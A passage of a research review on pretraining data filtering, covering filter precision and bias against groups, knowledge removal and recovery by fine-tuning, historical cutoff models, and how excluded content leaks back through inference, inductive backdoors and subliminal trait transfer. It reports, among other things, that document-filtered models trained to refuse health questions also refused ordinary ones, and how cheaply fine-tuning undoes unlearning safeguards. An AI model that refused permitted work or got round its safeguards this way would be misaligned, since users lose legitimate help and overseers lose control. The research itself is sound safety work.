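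Nobody knows the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filter on its real corpus, because labelling enough documents to measure it would have been too much work. O'Brien and colleagues think it wrongly removes many documents. Their test results are a poor guide to its precision because more than a third of the test documents were targets, meaning documents the filter was meant to remove. The harsher version of the filter removed about 35 million documents from the main corpus. If targets made up 0.1% of that corpus, at most 1.2% of the removed documents were targets.

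The researchers also published a few randomly chosen documents that both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged. Several were biomedical papers, which the filters were meant to catch. Others were a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and the Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short in March 2020. The filters often flagged non-technical writing about COVID-19. Losing a random 1% of a corpus would hardly matter, but these losses cluster around one subject, so a model could end up knowing less about the social and economic history of the pandemic than about the years before it.

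### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop the whole basketball article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that removes single tokens instead. The filter targeted medicine, again as a stand-in, because the models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Its definition of medicine came mostly from the topics in three sets of exam questions, so it includes neurology and virology but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. Someone who wanted a model to know no medicine at all might define it differently.

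Labelling every word of a text by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal vectors into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They made their labels in three steps:

1. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. One language model described each feature in words, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
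2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above the average.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this is meant to mark the whole phrase and not just the last word.

They chose these cut-offs mostly by looking at the results. Labelling an entire corpus this way would cost too much, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

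Rathi and Radford tried two ways of excluding the marked tokens. In the first, called loss masking, the model is not trained to predict the marked tokens but still receives them as context for predicting later ones. The second, stricter method also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

Filtering by token is more precise than filtering by document. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but by their labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter has to leave many of these tokens in or throw out most of the corpus. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering by token did less damage than filtering by document to what the models learned about biology.

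When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in errors made the token filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more harmless text, and models trained on what remained did somewhat worse on everything. For their main results, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, but a developer worried about weapons would probably care more about recall.

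### Whose text filters remove

Mistakes can cluster around groups of people as well as subjects. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) documented an early example in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which examined C4, a widely used corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of the web. C4's makers had dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. This disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. When Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the rule, they got 395 million documents instead of 365 million, and 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion. The list had removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain at least one listed word.

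In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Another list, Hatebase, is meant to catch slurs, but "married to" was among its most frequent matches. Three classifiers for toxic language each removed less than 1% of mentions, and two of them removed mentions of women more than twice as often as mentions of men.

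Part of this difference comes from what the pages were about. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. A developer may have good reasons to leave out pornography, but doing so changes which women the corpus mentions. The count covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat everyone else.

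A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary words for gender and origin as well. It tested four filters: the C4 word list, Hatebase, a toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are programs that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT because HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

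| Sentences mentioning | C4 word list | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
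| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, not 76.8% of all sentences about them, and the share could be high partly because the other filters flagged few of them. The figures for Central America are so extreme that they may come from many near-identical sentences on a few websites. The audit gives good evidence that word lists and guardrails treat groups differently within this set, but the earlier counts by Stranisci and Hardmeier are a better guide to how much a filter removes from a corpus.

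Stranisci and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, which one annotator wanted to keep to help people with warts.

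Both annotators were linguistics students on an internship. They agreed 85% of the time, but two people who want to keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only moderate at 0.46, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The 88.5% figure is also not an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Still, the base-rate arithmetic makes a figure of that size unsurprising.

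The annotators' reasons show how hard it is to label text fairly. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advert for call girls, so that sex workers would not disappear from the corpus. They also wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint. All three guardrails had flagged the example the researchers quote, an attack on the Democratic Party over immigration, but none of the filters had flagged it.

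Stranisci and colleagues call this pattern "epistemic erasure" and treat it as a kind of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. A jury commits such a wrong when it disbelieves a witness because of his race. A filter could contribute to a similar wrong if it removed a group's own accounts of its life, because the model would then learn about the group mainly from outsiders.

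However, the audit counted sentences that mention a group, regardless of who wrote them. Removing insults against transgender people also removes mentions of them, and few would call that unjust. The charge of injustice is more convincing when a filter removes what members of a group wrote themselves, such as the pages in African American English that the C4 list removed, or the 16 sentences that the annotators wanted to keep as first-person testimony.

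### Quality filters and the viewpoints they favour

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that used Wikipedia as its model of good writing, and it removed between 11% and 17% of the mentions of people, depending on the group. Another, modelled on web pages popular with Reddit users, removed between 33% and 45%. Both removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. They also removed toxic sentences less often than other text, so filtering for quality cannot replace filtering for safety.

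*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes several types of quality filter. One uses a small classifier trained to recognise good text, another uses a language model to score documents against a written definition, and a third keeps text that resembles a reference model's training data. All of them need someone to supply examples or a definition of quality, and according to the review, these filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

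In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The filter gives a page a higher score the more it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, rather than random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores did not match ratings of how factual news sources are.

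The filter favoured city schools because of its reference texts, which Reddit users had helped to select, so nobody at OpenAI needed to prefer those schools. The Reddit users were mostly young men, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. Gururangan and colleagues measured topic, style and place rather than opinion, so they did not show that the filter favours one party's views. But political views in the United States vary with education and between urban and rural areas, so a filter that favours writing from some places will probably favour some views as well, which is indirect influence in Alston's terms.

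Developers accept these side effects because they expect models to learn more from better text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested that expectation by training models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. It scored the models on how well they predicted three collections of cleaned or educational text, a test that should favour filtering. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, provided they trained for long enough. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped.

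Larger samples need much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a web collection of 240 trillion. They estimate that training on the whole collection would give better results than filtering it with RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters, at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Until then, filtering for quality still helps. The estimate could easily be wrong, though, because it extrapolates across a 24,000-fold difference in size.

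The result also has less to do with belief than it may seem. A model can predict text well on average and still be wrong about particular things. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages named it as the capital. In a brief check of four academic subjects, they found few pages that contradicted textbook answers, but they did not look at contested questions, on which web pages disagree much more.

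If they are right about scale, developers will eventually lose their main technical reason for discarding most of the web, and will have to defend what they leave out on other grounds. For example, O'Brien and colleagues took their main corpus from DCLM, which had already been filtered for quality, so most of the web was gone before their blocklist flagged anything about viruses.

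## Removing a subject from the training data

Several groups have trained models from scratch with and without a subject in the training data and compared the results. Pretraining is expensive, so these models are small compared with the ones most people use. Most of the experiments remove a harmless subject as a stand-in for a dangerous one, which lets the researchers publish their results.

### What filtered models fail to learn

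O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They tested knowledge related to biological weapons with the WMDP-Bio exam. A test-taker can score 46% on it by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. The first dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and the filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model on it. The second never showed the model the options together, and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

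The filter had probably removed many harmless documents, but the models' scores barely fell on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. The one exception O'Brien and colleagues mention is the version that skipped the classifier throughout training, which did slightly worse on general knowledge.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model whose size they give only as "medium". Its score on a multiple-choice exam about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so its margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction that the company reports. The model showed no significant loss on general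 knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology, although stricter filtering began to damage the last of these.

The model trained on unfiltered data knew so little about weapons that the experiment could not have shown a large effect. The experiment does show that a filter needs to be tested by training a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that included the classifier with the best score on their artificial test documents, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons exam than the one trained on unfiltered data.

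The small drop that Chen and colleagues found could reflect either missing facts or lower confidence. In the biology experiment, however, the filtered models scored at chance, so they probably did not know the facts at all. If they had kept some confidence in the right answers, they would have chosen them more often.

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect changes with size. They removed medicine from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, then measured how badly each model predicted the text of medical papers. They expressed the damage as wasted computation:

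slowdown = C / C′

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C′ is the smaller amount that a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical papers equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when single tokens were removed and about 30 when whole documents were removed. Both figures grew with model size. Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a moderate gap in prediction corresponds to a huge gap in computation, and a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model knows a 7,000th as much medicine.

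The largest models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology, and neither kind had a noticeable effect on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked the token-filtered models common health questions, another language model judged their answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and others were irrelevant or repeated one word over and over. This suggests that the models had no settled views, even false ones, and were producing medical-sounding text about things they had not learned.

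Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject also grows with model size when the training data is protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

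In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in the ability to predict viral sequences after filtering. The unfiltered models had learned that family best. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so it has the most effect on strong models and well-documented subjects.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than hidden knowledge

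Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of text. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing subject can add that knowledge back. Researchers use the amount of fine-tuning this takes to measure how hard the filter's effect is to undo, and to compare filtering with safeguards added after pretraining.

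Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions, but the answers stay in its weights. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge from a finished model. One of them, RMU, trains the model so that its internal vectors for text on the unwanted subject move towards a random vector, while those for other text stay as they were. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the vectors for harmful text in directions unrelated to their original ones. Both methods disrupt how a model processes a subject, but neither guarantees that the facts are gone from its weights.

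The two kinds of model had scored about the same on the biology exam, but O'Brien and colleagues showed that they differed by fine-tuning both on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its score, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models learned nothing from the articles that helped on the exam, so the other model must already have had the answers in its weights. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

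Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern with RMU. Right after unlearning, a model was much worse at predicting medical papers than the filtered models were. But it recovered quickly in the first steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect if they were learning the subject for the first time.

The measurements agree less well on how much resistance a filter provides. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. They estimated that filtering provided more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, one of the methods applied after training, in 1.8-billion-parameter models. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch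 up as the RMU model, but the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report even less resistance. They removed medical documents making up 20% of a corpus and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The largest matched its unfiltered counterpart after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Matching it took 230,000 tokens with token filtering and 150,000 when RMU was added to document filtering.

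The results differ from the biology experiment's partly because the models differed in size and in how much text they trained on, and probably also because the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which a model can get better at by learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues required a model to answer exam questions, which depend on particular facts. A claim that filtering is "ten times more resistant" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

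Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the missing subject harder to learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. On medical exam questions, however, its lead over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning. It also did slightly worse on general questions and biology than the model with filtering alone. This method does more than control exposure, because the developer uses the excluded text to make the model worse at the subject.

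O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that a misinformed model would resist fine-tuning better than an ignorant one. It hardly helped, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess what a right answer looks like, and that papers rewritten one at a time did not give a coherent false account. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that agreement among documents matters for implanting a belief. The models in this experiment were therefore ignorant of the subject, and making them reliably wrong about it would have taken much more work.

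Even the most favourable results show only a delay, which can be overcome by paying for more training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run as long as those in the biology experiment would cost about $50 in computing time. Full recovery might cost more, since O'Brien and colleagues did not reach it. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins for between $47 and $79. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is cheap but argue that good data is the real obstacle, because the exam and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. The need for good data protects a subject only if text about it is hard to find.

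So anyone with the right text can restore a missing subject to an open model with little computation. Rathi and Radford point out that developers can use this too. Because adding a subject back to a filtered model takes much less computation than training a new model, a company could give the public the filtered version and trusted users the complete one.

### Teaching a filtered model how to respond

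A developer who removes a dangerous subject may still want the model to recognise questions about it and decline to answer. A model seems to need some information about a subject before it can learn how to handle it. Research on toxic language supports this, since models trained on less toxic text are often harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally, then tested them on new ones. The models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The models trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

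Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, so a question about an unfamiliar disease stands out because the model was never trained to predict such words. This fits their finding that a probe on the filtered models' internal vectors could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as a probe on the unfiltered model's. The probe did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been filtered out. So a developer could teach such a model to decline all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to decline only those about infections.

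This may also explain why toxicity is different. A model trained without abusive text has still seen most of its words in other uses, so the text does not look unfamiliar. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. A precise technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that is never trained on them cannot state it. A model needs no such fact to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, and it can learn to do either in many ways. In their tests of models that another group had trained without toxic text, filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. Opinions may resemble propensities, since a model could form the same opinion from many different texts, but none of these experiments tested opinions.

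### Models that stop at a date

Some developers leave out everything written after a certain date, which removes far more than one subject. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several English-language families of such models. TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT have separate versions for many recent years, so that economists can test forecasts on a model whose training data excludes the outcome. Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and is meant for historical research.

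The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. That gap shrank by about half when the researchers dropped questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered.

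Much of the remaining gap may come from errors in scanned text. In a separate test, models trained on old books transcribed by standard software got only 30% of the benefit that models got from human transcriptions of the same books, using the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The style of a test also affects scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions about everyday scenes in old-fashioned prose, for example changing cookies to biscuits baked at the hearth. Their own model's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A test written in ordinary modern English can therefore understate the ability of a model trained on unusual text.

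Researchers check what these models do not know by measuring how much a description of an event surprises them:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description. For talkie, surprise rises after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in other historical models, whereas a modern model's surprise was about the same for all periods. In their results, surprise starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, presumably because most writing about an event appears in the years after it. A model whose training data stops in 1913 has only the first reports of what happened in 1912, so it has little evidence about the last years before its cutoff.

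Luo and colleagues also asked five models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table shows two figures for the percentage of events each model recalled. The lower figure counts only answers that gave the right year and some other correct information, while the higher one doesn't require the right year.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends in | Events before the cutoff (%) | Events after the cutoff (%) |
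|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5–53.3 | 0.0–0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2–20.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6–13.5 | 0.0–0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0–0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2–1.2 | 0.0–0.1 |

The models fail on nearly all events after their cutoffs, as they should, but most also fail on nearly all events before them. TimeCapsuleLLM's inability to describe the Second World War is weak evidence that its corpus contains nothing about the war, since it cannot describe earlier wars either. Before post-training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of pre-cutoff events by the stricter standard, compared with 34.5% afterwards. Post-training may have taught it some history, but most of the difference probably comes from facts already in its weights that the raw model did not report when asked.

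### What historical models reach unaided, and how later text leaks in

These models have not read about later discoveries, so researchers can test whether they would make those discoveries independently. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Michael Hla tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without making progress.

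Levine and colleagues had more modest success with programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed talkie a few short Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model had no knowledge of computers, but it had evidently learned enough about inverse operations to apply them in a notation it had not been trained on.

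These failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could discover from the same texts. GPT-1900, also by Hla, recalls at most 13.5% of the events before its cutoff, so it has a weak grasp even of its training data. Performance on the Python test rises slowly with model size, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

A gap in a model's pretraining data sometimes makes little difference. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) took a model pretrained on text from 1976 to 1995, trained it further on companies' earnings calls up to 2023, and had it predict which words executives would use in calls in 2025 and 2026. The model did as well as models pretrained on modern text.

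A success counts as discovery only if the answer was not in the corpus, and keeping it out is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and lists laws from his New Deal. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text gets in when a library has recorded the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The published description of one version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900.

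Luo and colleagues tried to train TypewriterLM only on text from before 1913, but it learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to their date filter, which used the date in the library catalogue. For a journal, that can be the year of its first issue, so the filter let in volumes from the 1960s. The same error could affect any filter that relies on documents' labels instead of their contents.

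The recall test would not have revealed how much talkie has learned about Roosevelt's presidency. By the stricter standard, talkie recalled 0.0% of events after its cutoff. Such a test can prove that a corpus has leaked but cannot rule out a leak. Vatsal measured how much leaked text can distort results in finance. Both NoLBERT-Calls and a comparison model looked better than they were when tested on years covered by their training data, but the distortion was 5.5 times as large for the comparison model.

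Post-training can also reintroduce what was filtered out. Levine and colleagues made talkie into a chatbot using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also had Claude rate its answers, which left an earlier version speaking in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only training answers whose words all came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

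The historical models come closest of any in these experiments to holding different opinions. The medicine and biology filters only removed facts, but a corpus that ends in 1913 also contains what people then believed about race, medicine and the roles of women, without the later writing that disputes it. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can offend users, and Luo and colleagues describe their model as having one possible worldview of 1913. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a modern model to play historical figures, its internal representation of the figures' false claims barely changed. A model trained from scratch on old text has no modern views, so it may well hold the old claims as beliefs. The tests of talkie and TypewriterLM measured recall and surprise, which don't show whether these models believe the claims.

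## How a model can learn what was removed

The historical models learned about later events from misdated documents, which a better date filter would have removed. But excluded content can reach a model even when the filter makes no mistakes. The model may infer it from the remaining text, learn it from another model's output, receive it in a prompt or learn it in later training.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

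A model can learn a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction of an unnamed place from well-known cities. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but the fine-tuning data never identified it. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess the answer from a nearby city. They also added noise to the distances, so that it could not just match them to figures it remembered.

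The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each place. The models named the right city 56% of the time when asked which one a label stood for. They could also use what they had inferred. When the researchers asked what people eat in the unnamed city and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, the models gave the right dish a 57% probability on average. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

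A likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so treating City 50337 as Paris made thousands of distances easier to predict. The inference seems to happen during training, because a model that had not been trained on the statements essentially failed the task when given up to 200 of them in its prompt.

This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts or patterns from across its training data that are not in the prompt. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the term dates from 2023, and later experiments found several forms of this ability. For instance, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could describe its own code as insecure.

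Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks shows why a filter would struggle to prevent such inferences. They trained models on single flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, evidence of this kind adds up as follows:

odds after = odds before × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × …

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th observation if the hidden claim is true, and qᵢ is its probability if the claim is false. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. No single flip is strong evidence, and Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the coins apart with 90% confidence. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 were poor at stating the bias, but for 22 of the 24, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the right coin. The filters of O'Brien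 and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues score documents one at a time, and a filter of that kind would keep every flip.

The models did worse as the hidden fact became more complex. Given only inputs and outputs, they could often write down a simple function such as x + 14, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the outputs came from a mixture of two functions and neither had a name in the data. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

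Their set-up also made the task easier than it would be in a real corpus. The fine-tuning data contained little except relevant hints, which in a real corpus would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 had also already learned about Paris, so it only had to link a new label to that city. If a filter had removed Paris from the pretraining corpus, the distances would have pointed to a spot in northern France that the model had learned nothing about.

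A model can also reason from examples back to a description it has read. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no samples of their conversations. One of them, Pangolin, always replied in German. After a conversation containing at least one German reply, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it also did so 49% of the time when the conversation contained no German, and it failed to identify the other two chatbots. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

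In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It may only have been playing a part, since when Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to speak as historical figures, the models' internal representations changed very little. But the result suggests that a model might still learn an outlook from its vocabulary after developers delete every statement of it from the corpus. Developers would also find it hard to know which vocabulary matters. Betley and colleagues offer an explanation for the bird names, but they note that explaining such a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

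### Combining facts that the filter left in

A filter may remove a conclusion and leave its premises. Suppose a developer deletes every statement of where Russ's wife was born, but one document says that Russ is married to Hay and another says that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on hundreds of invented facts like these. The models could recall each fact separately. They did no better than chance when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born, even though their training had included similar questions and answers about other couples. They usually answered correctly when they could reason step by step in writing.

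The failure was narrow. The models could answer directly if both facts had appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or if they had learned one of the two facts in pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. In a real corpus, most of the premises that a filter leaves in are also facts that a model learns in pretraining, from many documents.

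Even this sort of reasoning is difficult for small models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more and gave them prompts stating, for example, that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Without written reasoning, no model reliably identified Bob's birth year more often than it would have by guessing among the three possible years, although the largest model of one type was right about 50% of the time when the prompt contained only these statements.

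Larger models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions the figures were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

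These results make experiments on small filtered models weaker evidence about large ones. The biology and medicine filters were tested on models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, which would have been bad at deriving a missing conclusion from any corpus. A stronger model trained on the same filtered text might do better, particularly if it can reason in writing.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

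Models increasingly learn from text written by other models, and such text can transmit a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction. Afterwards the student is more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. In one test with wolves instead of cats, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

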